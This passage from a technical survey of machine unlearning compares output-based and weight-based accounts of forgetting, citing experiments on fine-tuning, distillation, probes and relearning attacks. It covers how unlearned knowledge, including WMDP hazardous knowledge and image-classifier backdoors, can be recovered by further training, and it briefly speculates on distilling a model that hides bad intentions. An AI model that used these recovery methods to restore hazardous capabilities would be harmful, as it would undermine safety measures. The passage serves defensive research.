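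All of this is consistent with the derivation, which shows only that the loss doesn't determine what happens in contexts of zero weight. But while the third view identifies where a behaviour could survive without increasing the loss, it can't predict whether the behaviour will survive there, because that depends on how the network generalises. Task inference suggests that removal should spread to prompts that the model treats as the same task, but it gives no way to identify those prompts in advance. In Palit and colleagues' model, the spread depends on α, which measures how similar two contexts are inside the network. Two models with identical outputs could have different values of α, so the output distribution isn't enough to explain generalisation.

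## Opposing view: removal depends on the weights, not on the outputs

Two models can give the same answer to every question and still have different weights, and further training starts from the weights. The opposing view is therefore that an account of outputs can describe how a model behaves after unlearning but can't explain what the training removed.

### Fine-tuning that changes nothing

The simplest case is plain fine-tuning on good data. Ding, Sharma and colleagues analyse it in *Understanding Fine-Tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, using linear regression with more features than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly, so the theory needs a rule for which one training finds:

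- Original training finds w_o, the shortest weight vector that fits all the data.
- Fine-tuning finds w_t, the weight vector closest to w_o that fits the retained examples used for fine-tuning.
- Retraining finds w_g, the shortest weight vector that fits the retain set.

They prove that w_t has zero loss on both the retain set and the forget set, whereas the retrained w_g has zero loss on the retain set but generally not on the forget set. The original weights w_o already fit the retained examples, so the closest weight vector that fits them is w_o itself, and fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged.

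Ding and colleagues reach the same result with projections, which show where the forgotten data's influence remains. Let P be the projection onto the directions that the training examples span, and P_t the projection onto the directions that the fine-tuning examples span. Suppose the retained and forgotten examples use distinct features, and split the true weights into w_r, which determines the retained labels, and w_f, which determines the forgotten ones. Then

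w_t = (I − P_t) w_o + P_t w_r

= P w_r + (P − P_t) w_f

Fine-tuning overwrites the weights only in the directions of its own examples. When the forgotten data and the fine-tuning data have distinct features, w_f has no component in those directions (P_t w_f = 0), so the model keeps everything it learned about the forgotten data.

Suppose a retained example has features (1, 0) and label 2, and a forgotten example has features (0, 1) and label 3. Original training gives the weights (2, 3), and fine-tuning on the retained example doesn't change them. Retraining gives (2, 0), so the retrained model predicts 0 for the forgotten example.

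Fine-tuning fails in the same way when features overlap. Suppose the retained example is (1, 1, 0) and the forgotten one is (0, 1, 1), both with label 2. Original training gives the weights (0.67, 1.33, 0.67), while retraining gives (1, 1, 0). The retrained model predicts 1 for the forgotten example, part of the way to the correct label, because the two examples share a feature. Fine-tuning still changes nothing, because the original weights already predict exactly 2 for the retained example.

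The third view also implies that a loss on retained data does not determine behaviour on the forget set. By the theorem, the starting weights determine it in this case. Both w_o and w_g reach zero retain loss, and fine-tuning ends at w_o because it started there.

In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) consider models with enough parameters to fit their training data exactly. Such a model already minimizes the loss on the retained data, so the gradient of that loss is zero. They therefore define the correct unlearned model as the simplest one that fits the retained data. This definition constrains the model itself as well as its outputs.

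The theorem doesn't apply to methods that train on the forget set. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* proves that gradient ascent can work in linear models, because its updates do move the weights in the forgotten directions. But further training on the retain set can't correct every error these updates cause. According to *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), this training can make a linear model agree with a retrained one on the retained examples while leaving errors on inputs that resemble the forgotten ones.

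### Masking the weights

Ding and colleagues propose setting the weights associated with the forgotten data to zero before fine-tuning. In the first example, this turns (2, 3) into (2, 0), which matches the retrained model exactly.

When features overlap, the developer must decide whether to keep or discard the shared weights. Ding and colleagues prove that keeping them leaves the retain loss at zero, while discarding them raises it unless the fine-tuning examples span the whole retain set. But keeping them also preserves some of the forgotten example's influence. In the second example, zeroing only the third weight gives (0.67, 1.33, 0), which predicts 1.33 for the forgotten example, compared with 2 for the original model and 1 for the retrained model. Ding and colleagues treat this kind of difference from the retrained model as negligible under their assumptions, but here it is a third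 of the original model's difference.

For neural networks, retention-based masking freezes the weights with large gradients on the retain set and trains the rest. It was compared with SalUn, which instead trains the weights with large gradients on the forget set. The table shows how often each model misclassified the forgotten CIFAR-10 images when the forget set was a whole class and when it was a random sample.

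| Model | Errors on forgotten class | Errors on random forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.0% | 5.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| SalUn | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Retention-based masking | 99.98% | 3.2% |

Plain fine-tuning fails much as the theorem predicts. Both masking methods also train on the forgotten images with random wrong labels, while plain fine-tuning never uses those images, so the table doesn't show that masking fixes the problem. The comparison between the two masks is fairer, and the differences are small.

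### Swapping parts between networks

Experiments on language models have looked for the knowledge inside the network. Each layer of a transformer has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP, which seems to store much of the model's factual knowledge. The MLP's output is a weighted sum

M = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_n v_n

The value vectors v are weights, fixed after training. The coefficients m depend on the input and set how strongly the model uses each value vector. Fine-tuning could suppress a fact by changing the value vectors, the coefficients or the attention.

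Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested the three possibilities on Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They trained each model to unlearn ten well-known concepts, using direct preference optimisation or gradient difference. They then put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one, five layers at a time, and measured how far the outputs returned:

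Recovery = 1 − (error after restoration / error before restoration)

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits over the next 30 tokens, on questions about the concept. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

| Restored part | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 at every layer |
| Attention outputs | Above 0.3 in middle layers, above 0.4 in later layers |
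| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at its peak |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve knowledge and left the stored knowledge in place. The result for value vectors is weak evidence on its own, since restoring a value vector can't help much while its coefficient is suppressed. The result for coefficients is stronger evidence, because the model recovered most of its original output while still using the unlearned value vectors.

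One weakness is that the restored coefficients come from running the original model on the same question, so they may contain part of the answer. A retrained reference model might also recover something if given them, but Hong and colleagues had no such model for comparison. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a measure that includes such a model.

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) also recovered unlearned knowledge by replacing a model's internal activations at a single layer with those of its earlier version. They caution that this kind of reversal doesn't show which layers fine-tuning changed. It may have changed only the earlier layers, or it may also have changed the later layers in a way that can't overcome the restored activations.

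Hong and colleagues also tested four unlearning methods on questions unrelated to the target concepts. The more a model's answers about those concepts changed, the more its other answers changed. They expected this because many facts depend on the same retrieval mechanism.

### Why stored knowledge can survive

A model with two weights shows how training can suppress an output and leave the stored value almost intact. Let the output be a × b, where a acts as the coefficient and b as the value. Start with a = 1 and b = 5, and train the output towards 0 by gradient descent on the loss (ab)²/2. At each step,

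change in a = −(learning rate) × b × ab

change in b = −(learning rate) × a × ab

At first, a changes five times as fast as b. If the steps are small, b² − a² stays at 24 throughout, so training ends with a = 0 and b ≈ 4.90. The output is then zero, but b keeps 98% of its original value. Further training towards the same target changes neither a nor b, because both gradients are zero.

A model that never had the value, with a = 0 and b = 0.1, also outputs 0. After one step of training both models towards an output of 5, with a learning rate of 0.02, the unlearned model outputs 2.40 and the other model outputs 0.001. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows that two models can have the same outputs and different gradients.

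### Outputs can't prove that a network has forgotten

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove a more general result. They show that any unlearned model's last hidden layer can be widened with a copy of all the original model's features, connected to the output by zero weights. The new model's last hidden layer then contains everything the original's did, but its outputs are the same as the unlearned model's on every input. It therefore gets the same score as the unlearned model on any test of outputs, including a comparison with a retrained model. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove a related theorem that a model can match a retrained model's outputs on all the training data and still differ from it in its hidden layers.

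These proofs show that such models exist, but not that unlearning methods produce them. To test whether they do, researchers train simple classifiers, called linear probes, on a network's internal activations. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that image classifiers quickly fell to zero accuracy on a forgotten class during unlearning, while probes could still identify the class from the image classifiers' hidden layers.

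However, zero recovery by a probe is the wrong target for unlearning. A model that never trained on pictures of cats may still separate them from pictures of dogs, using features it learned from other animals. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, many of them similar, even the features of a model retrained without the forgotten class allowed some recovery of it.

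Yong and colleagues compared hidden layers with those of ten retrained models, using a similarity score that reaches 1 for a perfect match. On images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, another retrained model scored 0.80 and the original model scored 0.58. SCRUB reached zero accuracy on that class and 99% on the others, but its similarity score was 0.52, so by this measure unlearning left the model further from the retrained models than the original was. Zero accuracy is a much weaker condition than matching a retrained model's outputs, so this experiment is mainly evidence against using accuracy to measure forgetting.

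Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar gap for backdoors in image classifiers. Editing either the last layer or a middle one cut the backdoor's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. But the trigger was still detectable in earlier layers, and one to ten training steps brought the behaviour back.

Proponents of this view argue that deletion can be proved only from how a model is computed. When a model has fixed, hand-designed features and a final layer computed by an exact formula, they can subtract a deleted example's contribution and get the same weights as retraining. This worked in all 2,400 deletions they tried. But a classifier built entirely this way was only 49% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with about 93% for the trained network in their backdoor tests.

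### The same outputs but different relearning speeds

Lee and colleagues tested the central claim by matching outputs as closely as they could and then measuring relearning. They trained small models from scratch using the design of Google's Gemma 2, so that they controlled all the training data.

The language models had 100 million parameters. The original model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the oracle (the retrained reference model) trained only on the English. The arithmetic models had 300 million parameters. The original trained on all four operations mixed with English text, while the oracle had more English text in place of multiplication and division.

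Lee and colleagues then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's outputs. The pretrained student, which they call the "reference" student, started from the original model, so it already had the unwanted skill. The other started from random weights. Both trained on the wanted and unwanted kinds of data, including Korean text and multiplication problems, to minimize forward KL to the oracle's predictions. The KL fell close to zero for both students.

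The relearning test trained both students and the oracle on the unwanted data for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens for Korean and two million for arithmetic.

The pretrained student regained the skill quickly in both settings. The random student and the oracle relearned it slowly, at about the same speed. The pattern held at all ten learning rates that Lee and colleagues tried.

This is stronger evidence than the probe results, because relearning measures something a developer cares about and the oracle is the right control. Small differences in output probably remained, since the KL only approached zero. But they can't easily explain the result, because the randomly initialized student also matched the oracle only approximately and still relearned slowly. The two students had the same target, data and loss, and differed in their starting weights.

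### Unlearn-and-Distill

The random student offers a way to make removal robust, but copying an oracle is useless to a developer who doesn't have one. Lee and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model, in two stages:

1. Suppress the skill in the original model with a cheap unlearning method.
2. Train a randomly initialised model of the same design to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs on the pretraining data. This is distillation, the standard technique of training one model to imitate another.

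The experiments used three methods for the first stage: gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU. MaxEnt trains the model towards equal probability for every token on the forget set, while RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction.

In all six combinations of method and task, the distilled model relearned more slowly than the model that had only been unlearned, and some distilled models relearned almost as slowly as the oracle. They relearned slowly even though the distillation data included Korean and multiplication, because they had learned from the suppressed model's predictions and not from the text itself.

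The weakest case was RMU on arithmetic. After RMU, the model kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% after MaxEnt. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the first stage makes a poor trade-off between forgetting and retaining. A student can learn whatever information its teacher's outputs still contain, so the choice of target matters here, as it does on the second view.

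The method needs far fewer labels than filtering the data before pretraining, which would have meant labelling all of it. The unlearning stage used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation stage needed none. But distillation into a new model took as many training steps as the original pretraining, so the method gives up the main advantage of unlearning over retraining.

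### Trading compute against robustness

To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model's weights instead of discarding them. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The setting α controls how much of the old weights to remove, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight becomes 40% of its old value plus 6% of a random one. The student then learns from the undamaged suppressed model until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the wanted skills, or until it has gone once through the pretraining data.

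Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the result of unlearning alone and 1 is the result of perfect data filtering:

Robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Here P is performance on the unwanted skill after relearning. If accuracy after relearning were 80% with unlearning alone, 50% with data filtering and 65% with UNDO, the robustness would be 0.5.

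More damage made the model more robust but took more compute to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. For arithmetic, damage helped little until α reached about 0.55. At α = 0.6, repairing the student took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as data filtering and used 60–80% of the compute. The amount of noise mattered less than the amount of shrinkage.

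The results were weaker on a model that Lee and colleagues hadn't trained themselves. They applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP, a benchmark of questions about biological and cyber weapons. Relearning slowed, but the model's general knowledge declined. The table shows accuracy after distillation on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

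| Damage α | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Lee and colleagues therefore used α = 0.25 for the main comparison, where UNDO's trade-off between robustness and general performance was about as good as that of existing methods. They attribute this to too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion used to pretrain the model, and expect a developer with more compute and the original data to do better. That is plausible given the results on small models, but they didn't test it.

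### Can robust removal be cheap?

In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, writing personally rather than for the whole team, argues more broadly that networks don't store capabilities as separate parts. Training compresses experience into weights that are useful for prediction, and each weight ends up supporting many behaviours. On this view, removing one capability means rebuilding structure that others depend on, which takes more work the more structure there is to change.

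On this account, relearning is quick because most unlearning methods barely change the weights. The underlying structure remains, so further training only has to reconnect it to the output. Lee doubts that anyone will find a robust method that takes little compute to apply to a finished model, and writes that "the goal itself may be incoherent". Low-compute suppression may still be enough when no determined attacker can fine-tune the model.

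According to Lee, robust removal appears to require a certain amount of damage to the weights, but that damage doesn't guarantee removal, because the skill could survive it or return during distillation. Lee has no formal argument that reconnecting old structure must be the easiest path for further training, only consistent evidence from experiments.

Lee suggests, explicitly as speculation, that distilling a model that hides bad intentions into a new model might transfer only the good behaviour it displays, because the new model would learn to cover the range of outputs it was shown, and hidden capabilities might lie outside that range. None of the paper's experiments tests this.

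Some theory supports the claim that removing knowledge harms a model's other abilities, but only under certain conditions. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) distinguishes knowledge learned in pretraining from knowledge added by later fine-tuning. If a test score for some pretrained knowledge has to fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit changes the score by at most K, then the weights must move by at least γ/K. Under further assumptions, a move of that size must harm the model's other abilities. Knowledge added by fine-tuning can be removed without this harm by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning. A developer who kept those weights could remove a planted behaviour this way, but would also lose anything useful from the same fine-tuning.

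The overlap between the forgotten and retained capabilities also matters. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) argues theoretically that forgetting damages retained performance when the retained and forgotten data have strongly related effects on the weights, but can avoid this damage when the effects are largely separate. Lee's argument is therefore more convincing for a broad skill like multiplication than for a single isolated fact. The pessimism about future methods is not settled either, since *Erase or Hide?* (2025) and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) both report better resistance to relearning without distilling into a new network.

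### How the matching views can reply

Lee and colleagues refuted the claim that matching an oracle's outputs makes removal robust, but not the claim that matching predicts which behaviours a model displays. Before the relearning test, both students behaved almost exactly like the oracle, including on Korean and multiplication, as distribution matching predicts. The relearning test then changed the weights, and matching the oracle's outputs beforehand did not constrain how the students' outputs would respond to that change.

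The strict form of the first view isn't refuted either. The (ε, δ) definition compares distributions over models, including their weights, and the pretrained student would fail it. A method that met the definition with ε and δ at zero would also pass every relearning test, because applying the same further training to identical distributions of weights gives identical results. Matching outputs is a practical substitute for this standard, and the experiment shows that it can miss differences in the weights that affect relearning.

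The random student is the best evidence for the matching views. It learned from the oracle's outputs alone and relearned at about the same speed, so outputs plus initialisation may be enough to predict how robust a removal is. The padded networks of Bhattacharjee and colleagues are possible but don't contradict this, because there is no obvious reason why a student that starts from random weights would rebuild hidden features that its training never rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show that if a model is a linear layer on top of d fixed, known features, its outputs on d independent inputs determine all its weights.

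Relearning speed seems to depend on whether the weights contain structure that supports the lost skill. A simple measure of distance between weights wouldn't explain the result any better than the outputs do. The oracle and the random student relearned at similar speeds, even though their different training paths probably left them with very different weights.

The evidence for "outputs plus initialisation" covers two tasks, one model design and at most 300 million parameters. The reply also includes part of the opposing view, because an initialisation is itself a set of weights. In fine-tuning-based unlearning, training always starts from a model that already has the behaviour, so matching the right outputs can't show that the behaviour will be slow to return.

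## Can fine-tuning remove knowledge, or only hide it?

If a model's outputs determine what unlearning has removed, two models with the same outputs are equally unlearned, however they first learned the forgotten facts. That history should matter if removal depends on the weights instead, and a fact that appeared in thousands of pretraining documents should be harder to remove than one learned in a short round of fine-tuning. The first prediction is an inference from the matching views, whose proponents mostly say little about how the original model learned. Lee and colleagues' oracle-matching experiment already counts against it for skills in small models, but the evidence on facts in larger models is more mixed.

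### Recovering some facts by training on others

When a fact returns after fine-tuning on the forget set, the model may simply have learned it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by never showing the model the facts they tested:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
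2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Test the model on V.

T contains no information about V, so any knowledge of V that comes back must have been in the weights all along. The test is based on a strict standard, which is that the unlearned weights and the true answer to a question should have zero mutual information. This means the weights should not be predictably different if the true answer had been different.

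Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and four datasets. Three contain things the model learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The fourth consists of random birth years for invented people, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. T had 628 facts and V had 157. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences and then retrained and tested with four-option questions. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They measured

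Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

For pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, at settings that lowered accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. With RMU on the event years, accuracy on V stayed high after retraining even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25%, the same as guessing.

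The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. The model would then keep roughly four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing, so most of the knowledge would have survived.

### The birthdays that did not come back

In the first version of the paper, training on T brought the invented birthdays back too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. It isn't clear why a few duplicates made such a difference.

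A recovery rate below 35% is about the lowest the test can produce. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never been trained on the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. This control is in effect the retrained reference model, because retraining without the forget set here means skipping the fine-tuning. A recovery rate below 35% implies an accuracy below 35%, and the sampling error can be as large as 5.5 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish the unlearned models from the control.

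The test can find hidden birthdays. In a separate experiment, Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on those birthdays to 35%, and training on T quickly raised it to 83%. But Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not reveal the rest, so the test doesn't prove that the other birthdays were gone.

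This exception contradicts the strong claim that fine-tuning can only hide knowledge. It also supports the weaker claim that removal depends partly on how the model learned the information, since gradient difference gave lasting removal of fine-tuned birthdays but only suppressed pretrained facts in the same model. The choice of method also mattered, because RMU did not remove the same birthdays in a way that survived the test.

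The model learned the birthdays later than the pretrained facts, and they have no connection to anything else it learned. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Deeb and Roger suspect that the timing is responsible, because fine-tuning may change a model only superficially. The event years give this some support, since an exact year is nearly as isolated as a birthday and the years were recovered. But a real event, unlike a random birthday, appears in many texts alongside its causes and participants.

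Research on models that handle both images and text also finds a difference between fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compares real faces and landmarks with fictitious ones that the model learned by fine-tuning. In both cases, the model lost the fine-tuned knowledge much faster during unlearning. In *PULSE* (2025), unlearning fine-tuned knowledge lowered a general ability score by at most about 10%, while unlearning pretrained knowledge lowered it by over 90%. These results show how easily a model loses knowledge and what else it loses in the process, but not whether the loss lasts.

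This matters because the field relies heavily on TOFU, whose facts enter the model by fine-tuning. Most of the language-model experiments behind the second view used it. The same methods may do worse on what a model learned in pretraining, the usual source of dangerous knowledge, so Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained information.

### How the wording of the training text matters

Timing alone can't explain how well a fact can be unlearned, because fine-tuned facts also vary in this respect. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same invented facts and changed only the wording of the training text. One of their datasets has 862 facts about 100 fictitious people. A fact could appear in one sentence, in three paraphrases, or in a paragraph with all the other facts about the same person.

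They then unlearned 100 scattered facts or, in one condition, every fact about 10 people. The score measures how selective the unlearning was. They plot the knowledge the model should keep against the knowledge it should lose as unlearning proceeds, adjust for the starting levels, and take the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means both decline at the same rate, so the method isn't selective. The table gives the scores for gradient ascent with one unlearning sentence per fact.

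| How the model learned the facts | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Three paraphrases of facts to forget, one sentence for the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| One sentence for facts to forget, three paraphrases of the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Three paraphrases of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Paragraphs, forgetting scattered facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
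| Paragraphs, forgetting everything about some people | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence, forgetting scattered facts | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Training on paragraphs had the largest effect. When a model had learned a fact as part of a paragraph, gradient ascent removed the rest of the paragraph about as fast as the fact itself. Giving each fact its own sentence prevented much of this loss, even though the same facts still appeared together. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model ties everything in such a paragraph to the person's name, so an update that weakens one fact weakens the others. Paraphrasing had a smaller and less consistent effect than their summary implies. On Llama2-7B, paraphrasing the retained facts did not change the score in the table.

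The unlearning method was the same in every row, so a theory that covers only the unlearning stage can't explain the differences. The second view's failure is partly excusable because gradient ascent specifies no target. But gradient difference, which also trains on the retained facts, showed the same drop on Llama2-7B, from 0.64 for separately paraphrased facts to 0.56 for paragraphs. A defender of the matching views could also point out that the models' outputs already differed before unlearning. On wordings it had not been trained on, Llama2-7B gave the correct completion an average probability of 0.47 after learning from single sentences and 0.68 after learning from paraphrases.

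Pretraining text looks more like the hard rows of this table than the easy ones. It states important facts in many ways and mixes them with other facts in running prose. This may partly explain why pretrained facts were so persistent in Deeb and Roger's test. That is an extrapolation, because Wu and colleagues studied only fine-tuned knowledge, and their scores measure selectivity rather than resistance to relearning.

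### Accidental relearning through shared wording

Forgotten facts can return when a developer trains the unlearned model on harmless data that doesn't contain them. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of accidental relearning, attributed the effect mainly to how close the new data is in topic to the forgotten facts. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, reran its experiments and found that the comparison was flawed because the datasets differed in size, so one pass through a larger dataset meant more training steps. When they used the same number of steps for every dataset and compared peak recovery, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. Facts about Harry Potter came back about as strongly after training on "Lorem ipsum" filler text as after training on descriptions of the character.

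Their own explanation is syntax, meaning the surface form of the sentences. They measured it as

Similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

The main experiment tested whether a Llama-2-7B model that had been made to forget ten TOFU authors could still give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors. The second contained questions in the same form as the test questions, but about different authors. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

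The second set brought back far more names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other authors' names restored the forgotten names within a few steps, while training on texts about the same authors recovered nothing, even though those texts contain the names. A model that had just trained on a sentence about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace still couldn't answer with that name, but it could after training on other authors' names.

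Yoon and colleagues explained this by comparing the loss on the stock phrase that begins each answer ("The full name of the author is") with the loss on the name itself. As unlearning went on, the loss on the phrase rose faster. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore suppression of a way of answering, which any data with the same phrasing could restore.

The cause may be a shared task rather than shared syntax. Questions that share a form with the test questions also share their task, since both ask for a name, so the experiment fits the task-inference account of forgetting equally well. The rerun of BLUR doesn't settle this, because on all three of its benchmarks the data closest in topic was also closest in wording, and the differences in similarity were small.

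Yoon and colleagues' remedy is to paraphrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, so that no single phrase can absorb the change. This kept the names from returning after 50 unlearning steps and did less damage to what the model should keep. This result does not contradict the finding that paraphrases made facts harder to unlearn, because Wu and colleagues paraphrased the text from which the model learned the facts, not the text used to remove them. On the third view, the remedy works because the training then covers more wordings of the questions.

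### Removal that withstood further training

The best evidence that fine-tuning can remove pretrained facts for good comes from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Their method, JensUn, replaces KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a target q and a model p with average m = (p + q)/2, this is

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The target on the forget set is a fixed refusal, "No idea", repeated to match the length of the original answer. The target on the retain set is the original model's output distribution.

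The argument for this loss concerns the start of training. If the model gives the target token a probability a, the total size of the gradient on the logits is

Forward KL: 2(1 − a)

Jensen–Shannon: a(1 − a) log((1 + a)/a)

When a is 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The retain loss has no gradient at this point because the model still matches the original. Forward KL therefore makes large changes that the retain loss doesn't counter, and Singh and colleagues report that the model never recovers from the damage. Garber and Tirer reached nearly the opposite conclusion with diffusion models, preferring forward KL because its gradient stays large when the model is certain. A small early gradient can slow unlearning or protect the rest of the model, and theory alone can't predict which will happen.

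Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had learned about in pretraining. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases of the question, both with and without other questions in the prompt. By this measure, the original model knew 76% of the answers. The table shows how much the unlearned models knew after 400 steps of unlearning, and after further training on unrelated data or on the retain set.

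| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated data | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Training on the retain set is the stronger of the two attacks, probably because its questions have the same form as the forgotten ones. JensUn also withstood some training on the forget set. After 200 steps on the forgotten questions from two subjects, the model correctly answered 5% of the questions on the other three, and after 1,000 steps it correctly answered 15%. In another run, Singh and colleagues had the model unlearn only the Salem witch trials and then trained it on up to 10 of the 20 questions, which brought back the answer to at most one of the remaining questions. Storing the weights at lower precision, which can undo some unlearning methods, recovered nothing.

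These results are evidence against any claim that measured outputs are enough to judge unlearning. The KL and JensUn models scored almost equally low after unlearning, but after further training on unrelated data, KL scored 43% and JensUn 3%. The length of unlearning also mattered. JensUn's score had already fallen to 0% after 200 steps, but training on the retain set then raised it to 23%, compared with 3% when unlearning ran for 400 steps. The second 200 steps therefore had an important effect that the test of answers couldn't detect. That effect might still have been visible in the full output distribution, for example as a further fall in the probability of the correct answers, so these results don't rule out the stricter form of the matching views.

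This result calls for caution because Singh and colleagues chose facts with fewer connections to the rest of the training text than famous facts have, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such facts are easier to remove. The result also depends on how hard the attacker tries. RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, failed once Deeb and Roger searched widely enough over learning rates and training lengths. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), an extension of Singh and colleagues' method called JensUn++ kept earlier subjects from resurfacing while three models unlearned four subjects in turn, but this is a milder test than training on forgotten facts.

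### More selective updates

Another approach is to change less of the model. According to *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also makes it forget that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. Much of the update apparently weakens the model's understanding of the word "capital". If so, training on other capitals would restore the fact about Paris, much as training on other names restored knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors.

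MUDMAN has two main parts. One allows a weight to change only when the unlearning gradient and the gradient from retained examples have the same sign. The other is meta-learning, in which a copy of the model keeps relearning the unwanted knowledge and the unlearning updates come from that copy. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) hypothesizes that ordinary unlearning makes the relevant circuits dormant, after which training can no longer locate them. The earlier two-weight example shows how this could work. When a is 0 and b is 4.90, the gradient on b is zero, so unlearning leaves b unchanged. If a copy relearns until a is 0.5, the gradient on b becomes about 1.2, and unlearning can start to reduce it.

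MUDMAN resisted relearning 40% better than TAR, an earlier method that also uses meta-learning. In a reply to the progress report, Roger argued that such methods tend to be weak against attacks not used in training, and that accuracy on WMDP dropped surprisingly little. The response to Roger conceded that the method still wasn't selective enough.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) presents a more selective successor. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* explains why it might work and adds a related method, minor component unlearning (MCU). A model's internal activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many inputs share, and only slightly along the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly moves the activations along the shared directions. In a simplified model of training, the fraction of a change that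 T steps of relearning reverse is about

1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If relearning reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. CIR removes the shared directions from each update, and MCU removes them from the activations before computing the loss.

The experiments apply Deeb and Roger's test to Llama-3.1-8B, with WMDP's questions on cyberattacks as the forget set. "MLP Breaking" in the table is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of the MLP blocks away from their original direction.

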